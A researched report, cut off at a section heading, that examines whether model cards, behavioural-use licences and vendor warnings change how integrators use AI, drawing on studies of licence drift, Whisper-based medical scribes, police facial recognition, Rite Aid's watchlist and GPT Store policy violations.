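For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 19 people who worked on AI policy or advocacy in government, law and civil society about model cards and similar documents. The participants thought these documents were valuable, but many worried about their longer-term effects on people outside technology companies. One fear was that the documents would shift duties onto end users, who would have to find and interpret a warning that the developer could have acted on itself.

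The concern that published limits can shift blame without changing care is reasonable, because many of the disclaimers on popular model cards assign responsibility for risks to whoever deploys the model. Suppose a vendor warns on page nine of its documentation that a sepsis alert is unreliable for patients on dialysis, and nobody at the hospital acts on the warning. If the alert then misses such a patient, the vendor can point to the warning, and the hospital may find the miss harder to defend than if the vendor had said nothing.

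This doesn't mean hospitals are better off without the warning. Without it, the hospital has to discover the weakness itself, which The Regulatory Review's essay describes as shifting the burden onto the buyer. The interviews support the narrower point that a statement works better when it goes to someone with the time and authority to use it. The 19 people interviewed were well informed, and none spoke as an ordinary end user. Their answers are evidence of what they expect to happen, not of how often it has happened.

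### Online contracts as a comparison

Researchers have measured much more directly whether consumers read the online terms they accept. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. Because the study used browsing records, its results don't rely on people's own accounts of what they read.

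In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) tested whether people read documents shown to them when they sign up for a service. They asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, a social network invented for the experiment. Students could skip the privacy policy with a "quick join" button, and 74% did. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at normal speed. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. About 98% missed two clauses in the terms, one requiring users to give up their first-born child as payment and another about sharing data with the US National Security Agency.

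About 7% of the students rejected the terms of service, and those students had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted. Reading may have led some to refuse, but students who were already suspicious may have read more carefully.

These results are probably a good guide to the end users of AI products. A pupil using the algebra tutor is in much the same position as a student joining NameDrop, and there is no obvious reason to expect the pupil to study a usage policy. Both studies concern contracts, however, and someone trying to get a model to work may be more interested in a model card. But a card is also easier to skip, because nobody has to click "accept" on it.

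Business buyers should be more likely than consumers to read the terms, because they have more money at stake. An integrator that ignores Anthropic's terms could lose access to the model its whole product depends on, while a consumer who ignores a photo app's terms risks little. Larger companies also employ people whose job is to read contracts, and can sometimes negotiate the terms.

One careful reader can also be enough in a business. Bakos and colleagues tested the informed-minority hypothesis, an old argument in the economics of contracts that if a small share of shoppers read the terms and reject bad ones, sellers will improve the terms for everybody. One or two readers in 1,000 is too few to put much pressure on a seller. The five committee members in the hospital example were also a tiny share of the software's users, about 2.5 in 1,000, but their decision bound the other 2,000. In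 an organisation, the share of people who read matters much less than whether the person who decides is among them.

The smallest integrators may not have these advantages. A tutoring company with three employees signs up on a website, as a consumer would, and may have no lawyer and no power to negotiate. Even in a large company, a stated limitation may go unnoticed. A lawyer is likely to review the contract and the usage policy, which contain the prohibitions, but has little reason to open the model card, which lists the weak geometry score. An engineer who opens the card may be looking for the memory requirements and overlook the score.

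## Are use restrictions passed on when a model is modified and reused?

An integrator that rents a model from its developer receives the developer's terms. Many integrators instead use an open-weight model that someone else has modified and republished, and they will see the original restrictions only if that person included them. Anyone who later builds on the integrator's work will likewise see the restrictions only if the integrator included them.

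### How a restriction is meant to travel

Behavioural-use licences are meant to solve this by making each recipient responsible for informing the next. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, for example, cover the open-weight Gemma models released before Gemma 4. Anyone who distributes one of these models, or a modified version, must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreement with recipients. They must also tell recipients that the restrictions apply, give them a copy of Google's terms and mark any files they have changed. A company that only lets customers query Gemma through an API has much the same duties, because Google counts an online service as distribution.

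Copyleft software licences such as the GPL work in a similar way, requiring modified versions to stay under the same licence. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use and mainly require people to keep the licence text and copyright notices. If someone republishes a modified Gemma model with only an Apache 2.0 label, Gemma's use restrictions are no longer visible to users. This is licence drift, the loss or change of licence terms as people modify a model, republish it or build it into software.

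Google also states in its terms that anyone who uses a Gemma model or a derivative accepts them, which would make it unnecessary to pass them on. But Chae and colleagues point out that US courts have generally been sceptical of linked terms that a user had no notice of. Google's terms therefore probably bind a later recipient only if somebody attached them.

### A Gemma model on its way to an app

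Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which the terms incorporate, bans generating or distributing spam. The ban goes further than US law, which permits a good deal of unsolicited marketing email.

Suppose a programmer downloads Gemma 2 from Google's page. The programmer can read the terms there, including the ban on spam. Using the model counts as accepting those terms, so the ban binds the programmer.

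The programmer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on a collection of sales emails. They upload the new version to Hugging Face with "Apache 2.0" in the licence field and no copy of Google's terms. The programmer has broken the duty to pass the terms on, and is still bound by the ban. This could be an honest mistake, because someone might assume that the code's licence also covers the weights. According to a licence note in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the Gemma 2 code is under Apache 2.0 but the weights are not. Google probably doesn't know that this copy exists.

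Next, a start-up searches Hugging Face for a model that writes good sales emails, finds this one, and builds an app that sends them in bulk to strangers. The start-up sees a licence that allows this. The card names Gemma as the base model, so the start-up might look up Google's terms, but it isn't told to. It has no agreement with Google, unless a court infers one from its use of the model. But the programmer could not grant permission that Google had withheld, so if copyright covers the weights, the start-up may have no valid licence. It has no reason to suspect this, so the ban doesn't influence what it builds.

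The app's customers accept the start-up's terms, which mention neither Gemma nor spam. They don't know about Google's ban, and it doesn't bind them. If Google later finds the relabelled model, it can end the programmer's rights and demand that the programmer delete every copy, but the start-up's copy will keep running on its own servers. Even if the programmer corrects the label, the start-up won't find out unless it looks at the page again.

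Some repackaged models keep the original terms. Mozilla's version of Gemma 2 on Hugging Face, for example, reproduces Google's conditions. Google released its newest models, Gemma 4, under Apache 2.0, which removes the restrictions altogether. But the older terms still apply to earlier Gemma models and their variants, and Google's *Gemma 4* launch announcement says developers had already made more than 100,000 variants by then.

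### From one model to the next

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and used the tags that link a fine-tuned model to its "parent" to compare their licences. The licences differed in 14.98% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs, or about 48,000 cases.

Licence changes mostly ran in one direction. For each pair of licences, Laufer and colleagues checked whether more models moved from the first to the second or the other way round, then ranked the licences to fit as many of the changes as possible. The best ranking fitted 84% of them. The Gemma licence came first, which means that models tended to move away from it rather than to it, most often to Apache 2.0 and MIT. The next seven were all versions of Meta's Llama licence, licences from the RAIL family (Responsible AI Licenses, the best-known behavioural-use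 licences) and a non-commercial licence.

The 15% figure is a poor guide to how often restrictions get lost. Most licensed models on Hugging Face have permissive licences, so models derived from them have no use restrictions to lose. The rate among models derived from Gemma or Llama could be much higher. On the other hand, a switch from Apache 2.0 to MIT counts as a change even though it gives users no important new freedoms. Some changes may also reflect labels that are incomplete rather than wrong. Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, are subject to both the MIT licence and the terms of the models they started from. A licence field with room for only one licence can't show both.

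Limitation statements are probably passed on less often than licences. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and that about 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". They measured length, not content, so it is unclear how many warnings were dropped. Google's terms require people to pass on the licence, but not the card. Fine-tuning may also introduce weaknesses that the original card could not have described.

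### From models to applications

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the next step. It gathered licence data on about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face and traced popular models into nearly 140,000 software projects on GitHub.

In their data, a "transition" from a model to an application is a pair made up of one model and one project whose code uses it. To find these pairs, they took 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files containing each model's full name. They then analysed the structure of each file to check that working code loaded or ran the model, rather than just naming it in a comment. Finally, they used a scanner to identify the licences in each project's files.

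In 128,568 of 362,424 such pairs (35.5%), the project's licence conflicted with the model's. About 85% of the conflicts involved a model under an AI-specific licence, the category that includes behavioural-use licences, and a project under a permissive one. Projects kept a model's AI-specific licence only 0.4% of the time, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences. Some of the copyleft matches will be coincidental, because developers often choose copyleft for their own code, but copyleft accounted for only about 6% of all the licences found in projects.

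A follow-up study with a different sample had a similar result. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced chains from dataset to model to application and found that AI-specific licences survived 4.2% of steps from model to application. One example is StarCoder, a code-writing model with a behavioural-use licence. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's. The sample covers only models whose developers name their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, so the two studies' survival rates are not directly comparable.

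The 35.5% rate depends heavily on Jewitt and colleagues' decision to count a conflict whenever a project used a model with an AI-specific licence but did not include that licence. When they applied the European Commission's compatibility rules for software, which make no provision for AI-specific licences, the rate fell to 3.2%. Their own rule better reflects what the licences require, but it may not apply to many of these projects. A typical project contains a line of code that names the model, and the weights download from Hugging Face when someone runs the program. The project's MIT licence then covers only the code its author wrote. Google's terms require people to pass on the restrictions when they distribute a Gemma model or offer it as a service, and publishing code that names the model arguably does neither.

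So the figure probably overestimates breaches. It is more reliable as a measure of how often someone who read only the project's licence would misunderstand what they could do with the whole, which would happen in about a third of the pairs.

The figure also doesn't show that anyone used a model in a prohibited way. The 314 projects that dropped StarCoder's terms may all be harmless programming aids. Many GitHub projects are experiments with few users, and the study doesn't cover most commercial products because their code is private.

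Commercial products may well do better at passing on use restrictions, at least on paper. *Third Party Terms and Policies*, published by the presentation software company Gamma, requires customers to comply with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and at least eight other suppliers. Databricks, which hosts models, lists the licences of the models it offers and tells customers that they are responsible for complying. Both companies technically pass the restrictions on to their customers, though probably few of Gamma's customers have read all of these policies.

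### Repairing the labels

Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype rule engine, LicenseRec, which encodes almost 200 licence clauses. Given a project and the licences of its components, it finds the licences compatible with every component and ranks them by how often real projects use them. It found at least one suitable licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications.

The 86.4% is the share of conflicts for which a compliant label existed, and it doesn't show whether any project adopted one. A better label would help by making the restriction visible again, but the project's users could still ignore it. For the remaining conflicts, the project would generally need a different model. For instance, a developer who builds a commercial product on a model licensed only for non-commercial use can't fix the problem by changing the product's licence. The engine also relies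 on the licence labels people enter on Hugging Face, so it would have accepted the Apache 2.0 label in the Gemma example as correct.

For *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported 60 licence conflicts to the projects concerned. When they wrote up the results, developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight of those, which suggests that some drift is accidental. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licences such as Llama 2's. The other 49 reports are harder to interpret, because developers may have disagreed, not cared or abandoned the project.

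### Why the terms disappear

Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the threat of legal action. This implies that people know about the terms and judge that they can safely drop them. Some surely do, but carelessness could produce the same pattern, and there is good evidence that people are careless with licences even when they gain nothing by it.

This evidence comes from Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues' 2026 audit of permissive licences, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. "Permissive washing" is their name for labelling something as free to use while leaving out the documents that the licence requires. They built 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application and selected the 28,724 in which all three had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label. They checked each repository for a copyright notice and for the full licence text, accepting a match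 of 90% or more.

| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number checked | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Full licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Licence text and copyright notice | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

They also traced the few models that had both documents to the applications that used them. The application kept the model's copyright notice in only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75%), although some of these applications may only name the model in their code, in which case they have no duty to copy anything.

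The audit did not cover behavioural-use licences, so it is only indirect evidence about use restrictions. But an MIT licence forbids almost nothing, so a developer gains little by leaving out its text. Well-resourced organisations did no better than hobbyists. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations on Hugging Face, seven had both documents. If people routinely omit a few paragraphs that are easy to include, many of those who omit Google's terms are probably not trying to evade them.

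The design of the two sites offers a simpler explanation. GitHub projects normally have a licence file in the main folder, and 74.2% of applications had everything required. On Hugging Face, uploaders usually enter the licence as a label at the top of the model card, which they can fill in without opening the licence or leave blank. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* and found that more than half had no licence entered.

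Many people also seem unsure what the licences mean. Wang and colleagues found that 21.1% of licence discussions on model pages were requests to explain the terms, such as whether commercial use was allowed, compared with 3.6% for ordinary software projects. Half of the discussions on model pages were still open when the researchers collected them. The published information can also be confusing. On one model's page, NVIDIA names its own licence as the one that governs use, then lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma use policy under "Additional Information". A developer could understandably copy the wrong one into a licence field.

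Jewitt and colleagues suggest two further misunderstandings in *Don't Trust the Label*. Developers may not realise that a model's terms apply to applications built on it, or may assume that the application's own licence overrides them. They also suspect that developers sometimes knowingly apply a permissive label when they cannot satisfy the model's terms. The researchers in these studies did not ask people why they changed the labels, so nobody knows how common each reason is. The best remedy depends on which reasons are common, because a warning on the upload page would help a confused developer but not one who had read the terms and decided to ignore them.

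### More licences, but no way to check adherence

Behavioural-use licences spread quickly after 2022. In January 2024, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted 174,163 Hugging Face models with a licence. RAIL licences covered 24.0% of them, up from 1% in September 2022. They also interviewed four researchers and developers who had chosen such licences. The interviewees wanted to share their work but worried about how it would be used, and one said that licensing was "not our expertise". It would not be surprising if people who inherit these terms also found them difficult.

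A year later, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, found behavioural-use licences on 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models. They describe adoption as growing. The number of models with these licences had risen from roughly 45,000 (including those under Meta's Llama 2 licence) to nearly 79,000, but their share of licensed models had fallen by about half. The fall may have been smaller, because Jewitt and colleagues, using their own categories, classed 19% of model licences as AI-specific at about the same time. Some developers had also dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence.

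McDuff and colleagues mainly argue that nobody can tell whether people obey these licences. Counting the models that have one is now fairly easy because Hugging Face publishes licence labels, and a code scanner can find software that uses a restricted model. But if a licence forbids using an image model for surveillance, the scanner can't distinguish a shop that counts boxes from one that tracks its customers, because the code that loads the model may be identical. They call for new tools, which would have to trace both where a model went and what people did with it.

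They add that large companies may have the resources to track how people use their models, while academics and small organisations may struggle to. A university laboratory that releases a model under a behavioural-use licence will probably learn of a breach only if someone reports it.

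## Do integrators keep within stated limitations in high-stakes work?

Outsiders rarely see how an integrator uses a model, but journalists, courts and regulators sometimes obtain the records. The best-documented cases come from medicine, policing and shop security. In each, the supplier had warned that the technology could be unreliable but had not forbidden this use.

### Whisper in the consulting room

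OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, in September 2022 for anyone to download. On the model card, *Whisper*, OpenAI warns that transcripts may include text that nobody spoke. It also writes, "We recommend against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where inaccuracy could badly affect outcomes, and strongly recommends testing the model in its particular setting before deployment. But Whisper's Apache 2.0 licence restricts no uses, and OpenAI concedes on the card that it can't limit a released model to "intended" uses. The Decoder mentioned the warning about unspoken words in *Whisper*, its news report on the launch, so the warning was public from the start.

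Two years later, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. The tool turns a recorded consultation into a draft medical note. Nabla estimated that the tool had handled 7 million visits. It erased the recordings, for what Nabla called data safety reasons, so nobody could later compare a note with what the patient had said.

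The wording of OpenAI's advice doesn't settle whether Nabla went against it. A medical note isn't itself a decision, and Nabla requires the doctor to edit and approve it. But the next doctor may choose a drug based on the note, and medicine is clearly a high-risk domain.

The wording also depended on how a company obtained the model. OpenAI told Fox (*OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*) that it prohibited certain high-stakes uses of Whisper through its API in its usage policies, but only recommended against them in the card for the downloadable model. Clinics received both versions. Another medical software company, Hint Health, had added the API version so that doctors could record and transcribe consultations.

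### How often Whisper invents text

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 audio clips through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. The clips averaged 10 seconds and came from recorded interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 clips (1.4% of the total). Of the 312 transcripts affected, 38% included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness. For example, when one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people".

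The method misses any invention that came out the same way both times, so 1.4% is probably too low for that version of Whisper. The 1.4% is also a rate per clip, and a 15-minute consultation contains 90 stretches of 10 seconds. If each stretch had an independent 1.4% chance of containing an invention, about 72% of consultations would contain at least one (1 − 0.986⁹⁰). This may be why some of the people Burke and Schellmann interviewed gave much higher figures, such as a University of Michigan researcher who had found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings. The calculation is only a rough guide, because inventions probably cluster in recordings with long pauses, and OpenAI has since updated the model.

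In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips through Whisper, and only 12 transcripts contained invented text. A random sample of 250 clips produced one new case. They found no comparable invented text when they ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, but that comparison favours those services because the researchers had chosen the clips because Whisper had failed on them.

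Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7%, against 1.2% for the others), who tend to pause for longer. Many hospital patients speak haltingly, so Whisper may do worse in hospitals than its average accuracy suggests. But the clips came from interviews, and nobody has published a comparable count for real consultations. The Associated Press story doesn't independently confirm the rate, because Schellmann co-wrote both the story and the study.

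### Nabla's reply

Within days of the story, Raison and Humeau responded for the company in *How Nabla uses Whisper*. They wrote that Nabla had spent three years and $5 million collecting 7,000 hours of medical conversations and training its own version of Whisper because of the model's "well-documented limitations". They also described safeguards. Software splits each draft note into separate facts and checks them against the transcript and the patient's other information. The product reminds doctors to review the note, and doctors can keep a recording if their employer and the patient agree. Raison and Humeau wrote that after 9 million consultations, users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue.

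Retraining a model for a new setting is a sensible response to a warning that it is unreliable there. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a security newsletter for the health sector, makes the fair point that a retrained product need not share the original's flaws. But if the speech model invents a drug, the fact-checking step may well confirm it, because that step checks against the transcript, which now contains the drug. The doctor could still catch the mistake from memory. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because doctors can't report an invention they didn't notice.

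Nabla (2024) also ran its model on the 187 clips from the study and found no invented text after three rounds of human review. This test is weaker than it sounds because ordinary Whisper had already passed 175 of those clips by December 2023, and a retrained model might fail on different ones.

The company's account of its motives is only partly convincing. The project began three years before October 2024, almost a year before OpenAI released Whisper, so it can't have started as a response to Whisper's limits, though those limits may well have shaped it later.

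### Medical transcription in 2026

The criticism doesn't seem to have slowed Nabla much. Around the start of 2026, Nabla reported on its website that 85,000 practitioners used its product, and in February Nabla (2026) announced that the health system M Health Fairview would deploy it throughout the organisation. It is unclear whether the current product still uses Whisper.

Whisper itself still invents text when nobody is talking. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested it on recordings without speech. The unmodified large-v3 version produced text for 86.88% of them, and adjusting the model's internal signals cut this to 27.33%. These are stress tests, so they are weak evidence of error rates in ordinary conversation. The problem can also spread to other products because, as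 *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out, developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts.

Other AI note-taking products, known as "AI scribes", have similar problems, whatever models they use. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) describes tests on two simulated consultations, in which all 20 scribes approved by the province had accuracy problems. According to the Western Standard, 45% of them hallucinated. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes that three deployed scribes wrote for 142 consultations, and found errors in about a third. Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that a patient watchdog in England found wrong drugs and diagnoses, and that none of the 27 scribes in use there was regulated as a medical device.

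### When police treat a match as proof

Police facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photos, often mug shots, and lists the people who look most similar. Suppliers and police departments commonly describe a match as a lead that officers must confirm with other evidence.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined whether police had independent evidence before arresting people identified by facial recognition software. It found 75 departments that used the software, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 departments were too vague to use. In 15 of the other 23, officers had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own department's policy.

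Each of the 15 departments made at least one such arrest, but the 65% figure doesn't measure how often officers broke the rule. The 23 departments may also be unrepresentative, since most departments keep few records. Uncorroborated matches can also be correct. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four arrests based on them, and one suspect pleaded guilty. Still, the finding shows that a written rule requiring corroboration often fails to prevent arrests without it.

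In St. Louis, for example, city policy described the software's results as "nonscientific" and barred officers from using them as the sole basis for a decision. According to the software's manual, a picture "needs to be high quality" for the results to be accurate. A detective investigating an assault nevertheless searched with a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The results included a photo of Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene. Officers showed Gatlin's photo to the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. The victim first pointed to another man and chose Gatlin only after prompting from an officer. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly for cutting off an ankle monitor while on release. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024, after a judge excluded the identification.

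The officers had a witness as well as a match, but the witness chose from a photo lineup made after the software had searched more than 250,000 mug shots for faces resembling the attacker's. A witness who sees such a face beside less similar ones will tend to choose it, even if that person is innocent. This kind of lineup mostly repeats the software's evidence, so a rule that requires "corroboration" without defining it is easy to satisfy and may offer little protection. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches, at least seven of them involving lineups like this.

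A correct facial recognition match can still lead police to arrest the wrong person. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after the software correctly identified him in a bank's video. Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque that day, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Checking the time of the transaction would have cleared him.

The clearest reform came through a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongfully arrested for stealing watches. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers must find independent evidence before seeking a warrant for someone identified by facial recognition software. Arrests on mistaken matches have continued elsewhere. The Daily Record (2026) reported that a woman was jailed in Maryland after a facial recognition error. Officers often ask for a warrant without revealing that the identification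 came from software, according to a lawyer quoted in the report, so the judge can't ask whether anyone confirmed the match.

### Amazon's 99% threshold

"Only a lead" is a vague limit, but Amazon also gave police a numerical one. Its Rekognition software scores how similar two faces are, and customers can hide results below a chosen score. In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos and got 28 false matches. Wood (2018), in *Thoughts on machine learning accuracy*, replied for Amazon that the default threshold of 80% suited general uses and that the company recommended at least 99% for law enforcement.

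In early 2019 Gizmodo asked the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, whether it followed this advice. A spokesperson said, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." According to Business Insider, deputies didn't see the scores. They saw five possible matches for every search, however poor the resemblance. Amazon must have known this, because *About-Face*, an analysis by the government watchdog POGO, notes that it had worked with the office to develop the system. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reports that more than 150 officers had made over 1,000 searches in a year, and that police credited the system with dozens of arrests.

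The threshold matters most when the culprit isn't in the database. With a 99% threshold, such a search should usually return nobody, while a system that always lists five people will return five innocent people.

The sheriff's office had a reasonable defence. One of its slides shows a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. Its policy also barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a match alone, and Gizmodo found no evidence of abuse. But the office had in effect replaced a limit that anyone could check in the software's settings with one that depended on each officer's conduct, and the Post's later findings suggest that the new limit was less reliable.

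Amazon told Gizmodo that ignoring Rekognition's 99% confidence threshold did not count as irresponsible use, and wouldn't say whether it tracked customers' settings. Yet it had criticised outside researchers for testing the software at lower thresholds. This inconsistency makes it hard to take the threshold seriously as a condition of safe use.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company and proposed a settlement. Zboraj reports in *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement* that Rite Aid disputed the facial recognition allegations. The details below are the FTC's allegations.

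According to the FTC, one of Rite Aid's two facial recognition vendors expressly refused to vouch for the accuracy or reliability of its system and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. The disclaimer mainly protected the vendor legally and gave no information about when the system would fail. It should still have prompted Rite Aid to ask whether anyone had tested the system, but the company allegedly never asked either vendor or tested the accuracy itself.

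A vendor also gave a much more useful warning: "Without good quality photos, an enrollment is not useful." Enrolling a suspect means adding their photo to the watchlist. Rite Aid did respond to this warning by setting standards for image quality. But it then told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and staff followed that instruction over the standards, regularly uploading blurry pictures from security cameras and phones.

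Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it generated over 900 alerts for a single photo, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Counting alerts per photo would have revealed the problem, but the company didn't track false matches. Employees acting on these alerts followed and searched customers, ordered them to leave, or accused them of theft in front of their families. False matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas.

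The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security and required it to delete the photos and any algorithms built from them. The FTC cited the vendors' statements as part of its case that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable care. So the warnings had consequences for Rite Aid, but only after it had used the technology for eight years and a regulator had intervened.

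### Why the warnings had so little effect

In all these cases, most of the errors harmed someone other than the integrator. A doctor who uses a scribe saves time on paperwork, while an invented drug in the notes harms the patient, perhaps years later. A detective with no suspects gets a name and a store gets a longer watchlist, while a false match harms the person misidentified. A business has more reason to heed a warning when the errors hurt the business itself, as when a shop's customer-counting camera gives the wrong totals. Lawsuits and settlements make integrators pay for some of the harm, but slowly.

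Warnings also weakened or disappeared before they reached the people using the product. OpenAI recommends "against" using Whisper in high-risk domains, but the summary on Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large* catalogue page, last updated in April 2025, says the model "should be used with caution" there. A hospital supplier could use Whisper carefully and still comply with Microsoft's version. Rite Aid's training materials mentioned false matches briefly or not at all, and the Oregon deputies couldn't have applied Amazon's threshold because their screens didn't show the score.

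Most of these organisations had a human check, but they left it to the last person in the process, and often nobody made sure it happened. Rite Aid, for example, later bought a system that required employees to report bad matches, then didn't enforce the requirement. After the Ontario audit, the province's auditor general recommended that clinicians confirm they have reviewed each AI-generated note before it enters the patient's record, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank. The auditor general also recommended having vendors' security documents independently assessed instead of relying on the vendors' assurances. Confirmation would create a record, but a busy doctor could still confirm without reading the note.

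### Evidence of compliance

These cases came to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often integrators comply. Some of the same sources describe organisations that kept within a limit or tested a product first, but it is rarely clear that a published statement was the reason.

Nabla comes closest to keeping within stated limitations, since it changed the model and publicly gave Whisper's limitations as the reason. But it gave this explanation under criticism, and it adapted the product for medical use, which is still a high-risk domain. The Washington County Sheriff's Office ignored Amazon's threshold, but its policy matched Amazon's other advice, to treat a match as only one element of an investigation. Federal investigators of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol used facial recognition alongside phone location data and social media posts, and the investigation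 led to more than 1,200 convictions. They would probably have gathered the other evidence for the trials even without such advice.

Some hospitals test AI scribes before adopting them widely, as OpenAI recommends for Whisper. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that over 80% of the notes in a pilot at one health system had no significant errors, while a small number had errors that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. They advise other hospitals to run a pilot before deployment and to have clinicians review the notes carefully. Such testing is responsible, but a hospital might do it with any new product, even if the developer had published no warning.

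Compliance is hard to document partly because a hospital that reads the Whisper card and chooses a different product gains little by saying so and might annoy a supplier it still needs. Contracts can also keep results private. The Hospitalist describes a study in which AI scribes' notes scored worse than human-written ones in all ten areas assessed, but the researchers could not interpret the results for specific vendors because of "contractual limitations". Other hospitals therefore couldn't use the study to avoid the worst product, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone stopped using it.

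In policing, secrecy hides both compliance and violations. Only seven states have laws that explicitly require disclosure of facial recognition searches, according to the Post. Reporters found no arrest based on a match alone at eight departments in its sample that had usable records. Officers there may have followed the rule, or the departments may have made too few arrests with the software for a violation to turn up. The article concentrates on the other 15 and doesn't explain what these eight did differently.

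## Do outright prohibitions stop the uses they name?

OpenAI only advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings, and Amazon only recommended its 99% threshold. A prohibition in a binding policy or licence should have more effect, because anyone who ignores it risks losing access to the model or being sued.

The effect of a prohibition probably depends on who is using the model. Someone who publishes a "girlfriend" chatbot knows what the product is for, while a tutoring company may break a rule against cheating without noticing. A bank's lawyers may drop a product just to stay clear of a rule. Where the model runs also matters, because a developer can inspect requests to its own servers but can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

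### "Girlfriend" bots in the GPT Store

Researchers have studied compliance most closely in OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. A builder makes a GPT by writing instructions in ordinary language, and can add reference files and connections to outside services. Because the underlying model stays on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI reviews each GPT before publication, prohibitions should be easier to enforce here than almost anywhere else.

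In January 2024 OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) reports that builders who broke the rules risked warnings, limits on sharing or exclusion from the store. OpenAI's *Service terms* make builders responsible for ensuring that their GPTs comply.

Builders published "girlfriend" bots anyway. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found several by searching the store for "girlfriend". When Al-Sibai, a reporter for the news site Futurism, asked OpenAI about such bots, a spokesperson replied, "We remove GPTs that violate our policies as we see them."

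A search like this shows that the ban failed to stop some builders, but not how many. Su and colleagues also examined 1,000 GPTs and found eight that broke OpenAI's policy, including two virtual girlfriends and two gambling aids. They had chosen these GPTs for a security study, favouring ones that could run code or handle files, so 0.8% is not a reliable estimate of the share of violations in the whole store.

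### Builders who advertised a forbidden use

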